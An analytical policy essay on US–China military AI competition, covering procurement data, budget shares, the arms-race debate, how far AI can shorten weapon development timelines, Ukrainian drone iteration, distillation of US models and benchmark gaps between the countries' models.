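*Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a study by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identified 343 AI-related contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records that PLA units and Chinese state defence companies published in 2020. The PLA was buying autonomous vehicles, tools for analysing intelligence, software that predicts when equipment will fail, and electronic warfare systems. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy estimated from these contracts that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI.

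A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) by Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou, covered 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. State defence companies and research institutes won the most contracts. But about three quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were outside the traditional state defence sector, and many were young private companies. The PLA, like the Pentagon, is trying to draw on commercial technology.

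The two CSET studies used different samples, so a growth rate cannot be calculated from their contract counts. Both also omit secret purchases, and a contract award shows that a unit ordered something, though the unit may still be far from fielding it.

Estimates of spending are rougher still. In 2019 the CSET researchers Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold put Chinese military research and development on AI in 2018 at between $0.3 billion and $2.7 billion. China's total military spending is also uncertain. In its 2024 report to Congress on Chinese military power, the Pentagon estimated it at $330 billion to $450 billion, or 40 to 90 per cent more than Beijing announced. The $1.6 billion in *Harnessed Lightning* is a little under 1 per cent of China's official 2020 defence budget of about $180 billion. That is close to the American share at the time, although the categories differ and the true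 Chinese total was larger.

### Chinese fears of falling behind and of a race

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles by people who worked in the PLA, defence companies and universities. These writers thought China was short of good military data, sensors and secure networks. Many believed the United States was ahead. They also doubted whether commanders could trust AI systems enough to use them in war.

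Gregory Allen, in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), reported that Chinese officials he had met worried about an arms race. One was concerned that AI would lower the threshold for military action, because a state risks fewer casualties when it attacks with machines. In a 2021 position paper for United Nations talks on weapons, the Chinese government urged countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI.

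These appeals may be sincere, but they also suit a country that thinks it is behind, since restraint would protect Chinese forces from a widening American lead. Chinese companies and PLA units kept buying AI systems after 2021. This fits Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which a government can fear an arms race and still take part in it.

Each side also follows what the other announces. *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), an analysis of NSPM-11 by Fudan University in Shanghai, was published 19 days after Trump signed the memorandum. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported the new command within hours in *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), along with the $74 billion the Pentagon had proposed for drone and counter-drone technology. Congress has not provided that sum, but a planner in Beijing who assumes the worst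 may still prepare for the Pentagon to receive it.

### How much fear of a rival explains

Replicator's purpose in 2023 was to counter China, yet its successor received only $225.9 million for 2026. If fear of China were enough to secure large funding, the money should have come sooner, so something else must account for much of the jump in the 2027 request.

Recent wars are the most likely cause. Hegseth cited Ukraine when he announced the new command. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting budget chief, justified the drone request by saying that drone warfare was "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield" (DefenseScoop, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as threats and criticises American forces for being slow to learn from modern battlefields.

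The lessons of war and the fear of a rival are overlapping motives, because any drone that works in Ukraine could also work against American troops. But they lead to different kinds of spending. A government that copies a weapon it has seen in use has good evidence for doing so, and is much less likely to arm against an imaginary programme, as the United States did during the missile gap.

Commercial supply is another driver. Technology companies had built capable models before the armed forces asked for them, and officials could see that their staff had worse tools at work than at home. The companies also have a financial interest in describing the threat as urgent, because doing so is likely to enlarge their market. Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, whose companies sell to the Pentagon, will help lead Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of future warfare and the technology it will require.

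Domestic politics then decides what Congress pays for. The Senate committee's summary lists $11.1 billion for buying and upgrading F-35 fighters, including 25 additional aircraft, and $47.2 billion for munitions, compared with the $6.2 billion for drones. Senators did have a military reason to favour munitions, since American operations in 2026 had shown how small the stocks were.

Even the White House has not always backed its statements on AI with money. Lackey (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that an emergency request for $87.6 billion, sent to Congress less than three weeks after NSPM-11, contained no dedicated funds for the AI software that the president had just ordered agencies to adopt. The war with Iran had meanwhile drained the accounts that usually pay for it. Lackey acknowledges that his company sells such software, but the absence of a budget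 line is easy to check.

Fear of China seems to explain the Pentagon's acceptance of risk better than its adoption of AI. The Pentagon would probably buy office assistants and cheap drones in any case, but without a race it would be hard to argue that moving slowly is more dangerous than imperfect alignment. There is too little evidence to judge whether the same is true of China. Fear of a technological gap appears openly in official Chinese texts, but so do fixed modernisation goals and an industrial policy that would favour AI anyway.

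### Whether this is an arms race

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, argued that military AI competition was not an arms race. He used a 1979 definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, under which rivalry between two or more countries must cause their military spending to grow abnormally fast at the same time. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation normal. In an arms race, the rate exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 20 or 25.

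Scharre found no arms race in AI. An outside estimate put US military spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. He also argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. He preferred the term "security dilemma", and has since repeated the argument.

His figure is now out of date, as later budget requests show.

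| US budget | Amount for AI | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 estimate, AI research and development | $5 billion | 0.7% |
| 2026 request, AI and autonomy | $13.4 billion | 1.3% |
| 2027 request, AI and joint command systems | $58.5 billion | 4.0% |
| 2027 request, the same plus drones | $112.1 billion | 7.7% |

The rows measure different things. Most of the 2026 figure was for drones, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025), and many drones contain little AI. The last row assumes that the two 2027 figures do not overlap. The $46 billion for the AI arsenal covers several years, and without it the $58.5 billion falls to $12.5 billion, or about 1 per cent of the budget. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told Breaking Defense in June that the department could not move as fast on the arsenal if reconciliation failed.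 Scharre's 0.7 per cent could therefore be nearly right for 2027 too.

Wallace's test concerns the growth of total military spending, not the share that goes to AI. The full US request for 2027 was 42 per cent larger than the previous year's budget, which implies a 2026 budget of about $1.06 trillion. That increase is far above his threshold, but Coons expects a final figure closer to $1 trillion than to the $1.5 trillion requested, which would mean little or no growth. China's official defence budget has risen by about 7 per cent a year in recent years, faster than the rate Wallace treats as normal but slower than his definition of an arms race requires. At the spending levels legislators are likely to approve, the two countries still do not meet that definition.

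A low share of the budget can still hide a lot of activity, because software costs little to copy and private investors have already paid for most of the research. In the January memorandum, Hegseth planned to take advantage of "hundreds of billions" of dollars in private investment that appears in no defence budget. Scharre had already argued that most private AI spending has nothing to do with weapons. His argument is weaker now that the Pentagon wants to put the newest commercial models straight into military use, but it still holds for most of what their developers sell.

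Scharre rejected the term "arms race" but warned that officials who believe they are in one may cut corners on testing, even if spending figures show no race. Hegseth used the phrase "AI arms race" in the January memorandum when telling programme managers to design systems whose parts they can replace at commercial speed.

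## Whether AI shortens the time from idea to fielded weapon

Hegseth's aim of turning technical intelligence into weapons within hours would require a huge cut in development lead time. AI can do some of the development work far faster than people can. But much of the time goes on factories, test flights, budgets and training, so the time saved depends on how much of the schedule AI can speed up.

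### How long weapons take now

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, measures the time from the formal start of a weapon programme to initial operational capability, when some units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, puts the average for the Pentagon's most expensive programmes at just over 12 years, up from the year before.

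The 43 programmes that had reached initial capability took 132 months on average. Another 17 had not reached it and expected to take 149 months. The auditors think the average will rise again, because several programmes have postponed tests or production decisions without moving their delivery dates. The average also leaves out six programmes that have not yet set a new date.

These figures are weak evidence of what AI could do in future, because a programme that took 11 years and finished recently began long before AI models could write useful code. But the programmes still under way are not expected to be quicker.

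The Pentagon already has a faster route, the "middle tier" pathway, meant to produce a prototype or field a weapon within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes that GAO reviewed entered this pathway with immature technologies, and many then struggled to finish them in time. The Navy ended one such effort, on an air-launched hypersonic anti-ship missile, without delivering a weapon. However, the F-15EX fighter, an updated version of a 1970s aircraft, reached full-rate production within five years. Its critical technologies were mature at the start.

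### What AI can speed up at each stage

Development stages overlap in practice, but each has some work that AI can speed up and some that it mostly cannot.

| Stage | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Searching past work, suggesting materials, running simulations | Laboratory experiments and unpredictable discoveries |
| Design | Comparing many designs, checking that parts fit | Agreeing what the weapon must do |
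| Software | Writing code and finding faults | Reviewing code and connecting it to older systems |
| Prototype | Planning the build, replacing some physical models | Making and assembling the parts |
| Testing | Simulated trials, analysing results | Flights, firings and repairs after failures |
| Approval | Drafting and checking documents | Decisions by officials and legislators |
| Production | Scheduling work, inspecting parts | Building factories and obtaining materials |
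| Training | Simulators and individual lessons | Practice by crews and mechanics |
| Doctrine | Comparing tactics, analysing battle data | Exercises, and changes to how units are organised |

Research can take decades, and the National Academies committee gives infrared sensors as an example. Scientists were looking for suitable materials in the late 1940s, but practical imaging sensors took decades more science and engineering. AI might have suggested better materials sooner, though someone would still have had to make and test them.

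AI design tools need good data about the weapon. One source is a "digital twin", a computer model of the whole system that updates automatically with data from the physical one. Only four of the 48 programmes that GAO assessed have or plan a full digital twin. The Navy hopes to use digital twins to build fewer physical prototypes of its next attack submarine. An Army air defence programme that had not decided whether to build a twin told GAO that doing so would require expensive tools and skilled staff, and that contractors might own some of the data.

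AI should help most with software. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 calls AI-assisted coding a "significant force multiplier" for speed and quality. But the instruction also treats AI-generated code as "unverified input". Developers must give it the same reviews and security tests as handwritten code, and a person must approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security. Checking the code can therefore take days even if AI writes it in minutes.

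Fast coding also does not ensure that developers build the right thing. The control system for the newest GPS satellites is mostly software, yet the Air Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on it before its acquisition chief recommended cancellation in late 2025. GAO had found in 2019 that the developers were failing to act on users' feedback and that the list of unresolved problems was growing. Similarly, the Army made three attempts at an augmented-reality headset over eight years, and nearly 10,000 finished units are going into storage, according to GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026).

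Approval depends partly on budgets that the armed forces plan several years ahead. It also depends on staff, and 40 of the 48 programmes reported trouble hiring or keeping them. One lost 38 per cent of its core staff in a year and replaced only a third of those who left. AI could do some of the missing employees' paperwork, which may be one of its more useful roles, but officials would still have to make the decisions.

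People also need time to learn how to use a new weapon. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study of Ukraine for the French institute Ifri, conclude that training cycles "cannot be shortened". Changing doctrine can take longer than delivering equipment. Ukraine had more than 20,000 Starlink satellite terminals by the summer of 2022, but its units used them unevenly at first and only began to form specialist teams to manage them around early 2023.

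### The arithmetic of partial acceleration

When AI speeds up only part of a project, the new length is:

**New time = old time × [(1 − p) + p/s]**

Here *p* is the share of the old schedule that AI affects, and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes. The formula is known as Amdahl's law, and computer engineers use it to work out how much faster a program will run when only part of it can use extra processors.

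Suppose a new aircraft or missile takes 120 months, and AI makes 30 per cent of the work ten times faster. The 36 months that AI affects shrink to 3.6, but the other 84 stay the same, so the programme still takes about 88 months. If a software project takes 12 months and AI makes 90 per cent of the work ten times faster, the project takes about 2.3 months.

| Speed of the work that AI affects | 120-month programme, 30% affected | 12-month software project, 90% affected |
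|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 102 months | 6.6 months |
| Ten times as fast | 88 months | 2.3 months |
| Instant | 84 months | 1.2 months |

The shares are invented, but they show why further improvements in AI soon make little difference to the length of a long programme. Making the AI-assisted work instant rather than ten times faster saves less than four months out of 120. AI would have to speed up about 56 per cent of the schedule tenfold to halve the programme. If the 149-month programmes in the GAO figures were shortened by the same proportion as the 120-month example, they would still take about nine years.

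The formula assumes that the stages follow one another and that the rest of the work does not change, but neither is always true. If engineers write the software while a factory builds the airframe, finishing the software early saves no time unless the factory was waiting for it. AI can also create work for people. In the software example, 1.2 months of human work remain, and if reviewers' having more code to check doubles that, the project takes about 3.5 months instead of 2.3. But a simulation that reveals a design fault early could save a round of rebuilding and testing, and the formula would then underestimate the time saved.

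A software update has another advantage unrelated to AI. The drone that receives it already exists, its crew can already fly it, and developers can copy the update to thousands of drones at almost no cost. A new missile has to go through every stage, and then a factory has to build each one.

### How fast drones change in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence that weapons can change quickly. David Petraeus, a retired US general and former CIA director, has said that Ukrainian software updates come in less than a week and hardware changes every few weeks, according to Fortune (2026). The drone analyst Samuel Bendett estimated that Russia and Ukraine produce new drones and defences against drones every two weeks to three months, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

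Larger changes take longer. Kostiuk and colleagues count eight phases of front-line drone development from 2022 to 2025, or about one every six months. Ukrainian troops began by spotting Russian columns with commercial quadcopters, and Russia jammed them from trucks. In 2023 both sides turned to small attack drones and portable jammers. Drones guided by fibre-optic cable, which jamming could not stop, followed in 2024. Machine learning became important only in 2025.

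Ukraine's rapid design cycle began before AI played much part in it. *How Ukraine's defense companies have adapted to two years of war* (Gosselin-Malo, 2024) reported in February 2024 that some Ukrainian products were already becoming obsolete within months. CEPA attributes design cycles of weeks rather than years to feedback from the battlefield. Engineers can learn within days whether a change works, because soldiers use it in combat.

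AI inside a drone also has a different effect from AI that helps to build one. A model that guides a drone to its target after jamming cuts the radio link makes the drone more effective. It shortens development only if engineers can answer a new jammer with a software update where they once needed new hardware. That substitution seems plausible for guidance, but less so for batteries or motors.

Software for coordinating drones depends on combat data, which takes time to collect. The Ukrainian company Swarmer trained its software on data from more than 82,000 combat missions. Units that use it typically fly only three to eight drones at once, and Kostiuk and colleagues found that front-line troops were cautious about larger swarms.

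Production can delay even a simple idea. Ukraine began experimenting with fibre-optic drones in 2022 but had trouble making them in large numbers. Russia saw the technology and increased its own production from November 2024. Money is also a limit, since the Ukrainian government can afford only about a third of what the country's arms industry could make.

Even fast revision can produce a countermeasure too late. Early in the summer of 2026, nearly half of Russia's new jet-powered attack drones were getting past Ukrainian defences. Within a few months Ukraine was intercepting 77.4 per cent of them, according to figures cited in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026). That was fast by peacetime standards, but many drones got through in the meantime. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* reports that Maria Berlinska, who leads a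 Ukrainian drone-training project, wants engineers to forecast Russian developments six months to a year ahead. Accurate forecasts could give engineers more time than most drone revisions take.

Most of these changes revise existing products, so their timing cannot be compared directly with the 12-year average for major US weapons. Changing a drone in two weeks does not show that a team could develop a new fighter quickly. The National Academies committee points out that even improvised drones rely on materials, controls and communications that other people developed long before the war.

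### Replicator and the missed July deadline

The Pentagon tried to field drones quickly without a war to guide it. In August 2023 it announced that Replicator would field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By August 2025 it had fielded only hundreds, according to a former official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). Current and former officials gave DefenseScoop (2025) a similar estimate. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the exact number is classified. Officials told MeriTalk that thousands more were on contract but not yet fielded.

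The online magazine Responsible Statecraft reported that some of the systems were unreliable, or too expensive or slow to build in large numbers. Others were only concepts when the Pentagon chose them, and the Pentagon lacked software to command different kinds of drone together. AI coding tools might have helped with the software, but they could have done much less to speed up production.

The buying process was another obstacle. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, told Congress in October 2023 that the Pentagon's acquisition system was "simply not capable" of meeting Replicator's timetable, except in very limited circumstances. The programme's second phase supports his point. The Pentagon announced it in September 2024 to buy defences against small drones, and according to MeriTalk it focuses on systems already in production. The first purchase came only in January 2026, more than 15 months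 later. If the products already existed, faster design could have done little to shorten that delay.

Replicator was still quick by Pentagon standards. It delivered hundreds of drones in two years, though small drones are far simpler than the submarines and aircraft that dominate the GAO average. Its supporters say its greater success was changing how the Pentagon buys weapons. Management problems remain, and GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) says the Navy should address its leadership and organisation to meet urgent needs for such systems.

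The Pentagon has since missed an easier target. It had planned to hold the first demonstrations of the seven pace-setting projects that Hegseth announced in January in July 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), a commentary published on 18 August, reports that the Pentagon missed that deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status. Kane and Chaudhry may not have known of secret demonstrations. The missed deadline is still a poor sign for the plan, because a demonstration is much easier than fielding and most of the projects are largely software.

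### Whether AI speeds up research itself

AI could have a larger effect if it sped up research, including research on AI, because better tools would then shorten later projects too. AI companies are a good place to look for this effect because they work mainly in software, can use their own models before anyone else, and do not need weapons test ranges.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal measure of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

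Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, gave a different account in an interview published on 29 November. The News International reported that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains.

The October report is the stronger evidence, because it is based on a measurement over time. Kavukcuoglu also has a commercial reason to describe the company's models as powerful. But the two accounts may be compatible. AI could do much of the work on each new model without speeding up its release, if each advance is harder than the last. The effect could also be too small to show up clearly. If AI doubles the speed of a fifth of the work, the whole project takes only 10 per cent less time.

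Faster AI research would help some weapons more than others. AI makes the quickest progress where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. But an engineer who needs a heat-resistant coating for a missile has to make samples and test them. AI may reduce the number of failed samples, but it cannot cut a month-long durability test to a day.

### Which weapons now take less time to field

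The case that AI shortens lead times is clearest for software in weapons already in service. Ukrainian developers were updating such software quickly with little help from AI, and AI coding tools should cut the time further wherever reviewers can keep up. General-purpose models for planning and intelligence analysis can also reach users quickly, because companies have already built them. In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of advanced AI suppliers cleared for its most classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. That removes one obstacle to Hegseth's 30-day target for new models, though staff still have to learn what each model can do.

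Small drones also reach units much sooner than most weapons do, mainly because of commercial parts and constant feedback from combat. AI has also helped since about 2025. A country at peace can buy the same parts but lacks the combat feedback, so it should not expect to match Ukraine's pace simply by adopting the same AI tools.

There is no sign yet that AI has shortened the lead time for new aircraft, large missiles or submarines. Judging by the F-15EX, starting with mature technology is a surer way to save years. AI may still shorten programmes that begin now. Saving a quarter of the time, as in the 120-month example, would matter a great deal, but it would still leave a rival more than seven years to notice the programme. A software change to a drone already in service might give a rival no warning.

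## Whether AI shortens one country's lead over another

A country that builds weapons faster with AI gains a lead only if its rival cannot do the same. American companies have the best models, and Chinese companies have matched them two to eight months later in most recent tests. Both sides' models have improved greatly since 2023, but researchers disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. There is much less evidence about which country is ahead in fielded military AI.

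### How a lead in models erodes

A rival can start catching up by reading what the leader publishes. Cronin traces today's openness to 1993, when the US government deliberately let companies develop its maturing information technologies and sell them worldwide. According to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), Chinese researchers now produce 23.2 per cent of the world's AI publications, so American laboratories can learn from Chinese work too.

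Some developers also release "open-weight" models, whose weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone can download. Whoever has the weights can run the model privately, adapt it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so downloads probably do more to spread Chinese capability to other countries than to help China catch up.

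In distillation, a developer sends many questions to one model, the "teacher", collects its answers and any visible reasoning, and trains another model, the "student", to imitate them. This saves much of the cost of discovering how to produce good answers. Companies often distil their own models to make smaller versions, but most American developers forbid competitors to distil theirs. Anthropic has accused people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba of using nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks.

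A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model itself, whereas distillation produces only an imitation. Thieves may also want the designs behind the model. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Knowledge also spreads legally when people change jobs, including knowledge of which experiments failed. The Next Web reports that migration of AI specialists to the United States has dropped 89 per cent. This could slowly weaken the American lead by reducing the supply of new researchers.

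### Chinese military researchers and American models

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train their own systems. The story, which AsiaOne carried as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), drew on more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, had analysed over 60 of them, and Reuters found about two dozen more.

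The clearest military example comes from PLA Unit 96941. Its researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries. The new model could run entirely inside Chinese military networks. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes what appears to be the same paper, which reported no significant differences in accuracy, completeness or concision between the two models' summaries. Reuters calls the unit an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles.

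Other examples are weaker evidence of copying from the United States. Researchers at a PLA university shrank an image-processing model so that drones could navigate and help choose targets after losing communications. A team at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a distilled target-recognition model in simulated operations at sea. Reuters did not name an American model as the source in either case. Researchers at the North University of China did use an American model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, but for monitoring social media.

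Chinese journals take one to two years to publish such work, so Cheung treats the papers as evidence of the minimum the PLA can do now. But GPT-3.5 was already an old model when the Unit 96941 paper appeared in 2025, and summarising code is a narrow task. Cheung calls distillation's role in Chinese AI important but "not decisive". Trevor Koverko, co-founder of an AI data company, told Reuters that distilled models remain less capable than the models they are distilled from, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026).

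The Chinese government rejects the American accusations and says that US companies use similar techniques. Moonshot, a Beijing company, denies that it built its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Cheung cites a test by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in which Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 answered that OpenAI had created it. These answers suggest distillation, but a model can also pick up such phrases from text on the web. In January, a team at the PLA's Army Engineering University published a paper on protecting models against distillation, which suggests that PLA researchers may worry about losing their own secrets this way.

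### What preserves a lead

Computing power is probably the leader's most important advantage. The Next Web puts private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, although these figures leave out state funding. A shortage of chips can limit the use of a model as well as its training. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. An army could have the same problem if it wanted to run thousands of AI agents at once.

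The US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reviews PLA requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and notes that many of these models were trained on US-designed chips. This link between American chips and Chinese military projects supports the case for controls. It also means the controls have not kept such chips from Chinese developers, who may have bought some of them legally.

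In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) argues that chip controls alone cannot preserve the American lead, because distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs. Data from Epoch AI, a research institute, fit the claim that a follower needs less computing power. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, almost six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Kimi scored 148 on Epoch's capability index, against 150 for GPT-5. Epoch's estimates imply that training Kimi took about one eleventh of the computing power used for GPT-5, though the GPT-5 estimate is speculative. Either distillation or better training methods could explain the saving.

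Defenders of export controls can reply that a developer who relies on a rival's model as a teacher stays behind that rival, and that Chinese developers with unlimited chips might already have caught up. The size of the gap cannot settle this argument, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls.

Secrecy can also help preserve a lead, since a rival must be able to query a model to distil it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help, and gave access only to trusted defenders. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai) also had strong cyberattack capabilities. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. If they are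 right, restricting access to Mythos Preview gave defenders some extra months but did not stop a rival from developing a similar ability.

Classified data may give a longer-lasting advantage. If a military refines a model on secret sensor recordings and keeps it on a closed network, rivals cannot obtain it unless someone steals it. Elbaum therefore wants the Pentagon to get new models before the public does and to refine them with fresh data from military operations. Early access would lengthen the lead only if the armed forces could use the models before rivals caught up.

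### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure the gap by taking a Chinese or open-weight model and finding the first American or closed model with a similar score. The lag is the time between the two release dates. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one index. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, runs its own set of tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

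Cyber skills get separate tests because they are dangerous and fairly easy to measure. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested models on 70 short tasks and on attacks against several simulated networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI has since tested a newer model in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cyber version of Epoch's index.

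| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023, general ability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, January to May 2026, general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026, general ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 | About 6 months in general ability, 4 in cyber |
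| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, cyber | About 4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 64 days when its weights came out, 93 days by 3 December |

Stanford University's AI Index concludes that the gap between US and Chinese models "has effectively closed" and that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025 (quoted in Business Today, 2026). Epoch, by contrast, finds that every leading model since 2023 has been American.

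The disagreement comes largely from the choice of test. Stanford's figure, a US lead of 2.7 per cent in March 2026, uses Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. If the leader's rating is about 1,500, a 2.7 per cent lead is about 40 points, and voters would prefer its answers about 56 per cent of the time. Two models can seem almost equally good in conversation even if only one can finish a long technical task. Tests of difficult tasks are more relevant to most military uses than Arena votes are.

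Estimates of the lag can differ even between tests of the same skill. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can train for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably more reliable.

The measured lag also depends on when models are released. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 to 93 days only because 29 days passed without a better open-weight model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth trend to each country's models and compare the trends, since two models rarely have the same score. The scores are also uncertain. In Epoch's May data, Kimi K2.6 scored 152 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, but their margins of error overlap.

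The measurements also disagree on the trend. AISI found that open models lagged by 6 to 10 months in cyber for most of 2025, so its July figure showed the gap narrowing. Its newest results suggest that the gap has since held steady. Epoch earlier estimated the lag in general ability at three months, slightly shorter than its figure for early 2026. All of these comparisons leave out unreleased models, so the true American lead could be longer.

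### How much capability a few months represent

If capability grows exponentially, the leader's advantage at any moment is:

**Advantage = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)**

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability by "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling every 3.6 months. In 2025, it had estimated that the longer-term trend was a doubling about every seven months.

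| Lag | Advantage if capability doubles every 7 months | Advantage if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 8 months | 2.2 times | 4.7 times |

METR found that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. At the faster rate, a model six months behind would manage about eight and a half hours. When progress speeds up, a follower who stays the same number of months behind falls further behind in capability. To keep the leader's advantage at 1.8 times, the follower would have to cut a six-month lag to about three months.

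The calculation assumes that both countries' models improve at the same rate. It also applies to software tasks, and a model that can handle tasks three times as long does not make an army three times as effective. For some purposes, the difference may not matter. If both countries' models can reliably recognise a tank, for example, the leader gains little from having the better one.

### Whether AI-assisted research could lengthen the lead

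A leading laboratory can use its best model to help build the next one. If that speeds up its research, the laboratory may pull further ahead, and its better models may speed up the research again. On this view, the lead could grow from months to years.

But this feedback alone would not lengthen the lead in months. Suppose a laboratory's speed of progress depends only on how good its current model is. A rival that reaches the same level six months later then gets the same speed-up and stays six months behind. The gap in capability still widens, as in METR's case.

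The lead grows only if the leader progresses faster than the rival does on reaching the same level. More computing power could have that effect, because AI researchers need chips to run experiments. Keeping the best models private could too, because it would stop the rival from training its own models on their outputs, which is called distillation. If the leader makes 20 per cent more progress each year than the rival, its lead grows by about 2.4 months a year, measured at the rival's pace. Distillation, published research and theft tend to shrink the lead.

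The strongest evidence that the American lead is growing would be Chinese models falling further behind over several generations, on private tests of difficult tasks. The time horizons of American models would also have to double faster than those of Chinese models. It would help to know how long laboratories use their best models before releasing them, and whether those models measurably speed up research.

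There is no sign so far that AI is lengthening the leading country's lead. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, when American companies introduced Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Those jumps could have widened the American lead, but the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 about four months after its June release. Google DeepMind's October report that its own progress had not sped up significantly is further evidence against a growing lead. The lead could still grow later, particularly if the most useful research models stay secret.

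### From better models to fielded forces

A country leads in fielded forces only when its units can use a capability that a rival's units cannot. Elbaum acknowledges that access to the best models is necessary for such an advantage but not sufficient, because the armed forces must still integrate, test and deploy them. The relation between the two leads is:

**Fielded lead = lead in models + rival's adoption time − own adoption time**

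Suppose the United States has a model six months before China and takes 24 months to field a system based on it. If China also takes 24 months, the United States fields its system six months earlier. If China takes only 15 months, it fields its system three months before the United States. These numbers are invented, but a difference in adoption time could easily exceed the measured lags between the two countries' models.

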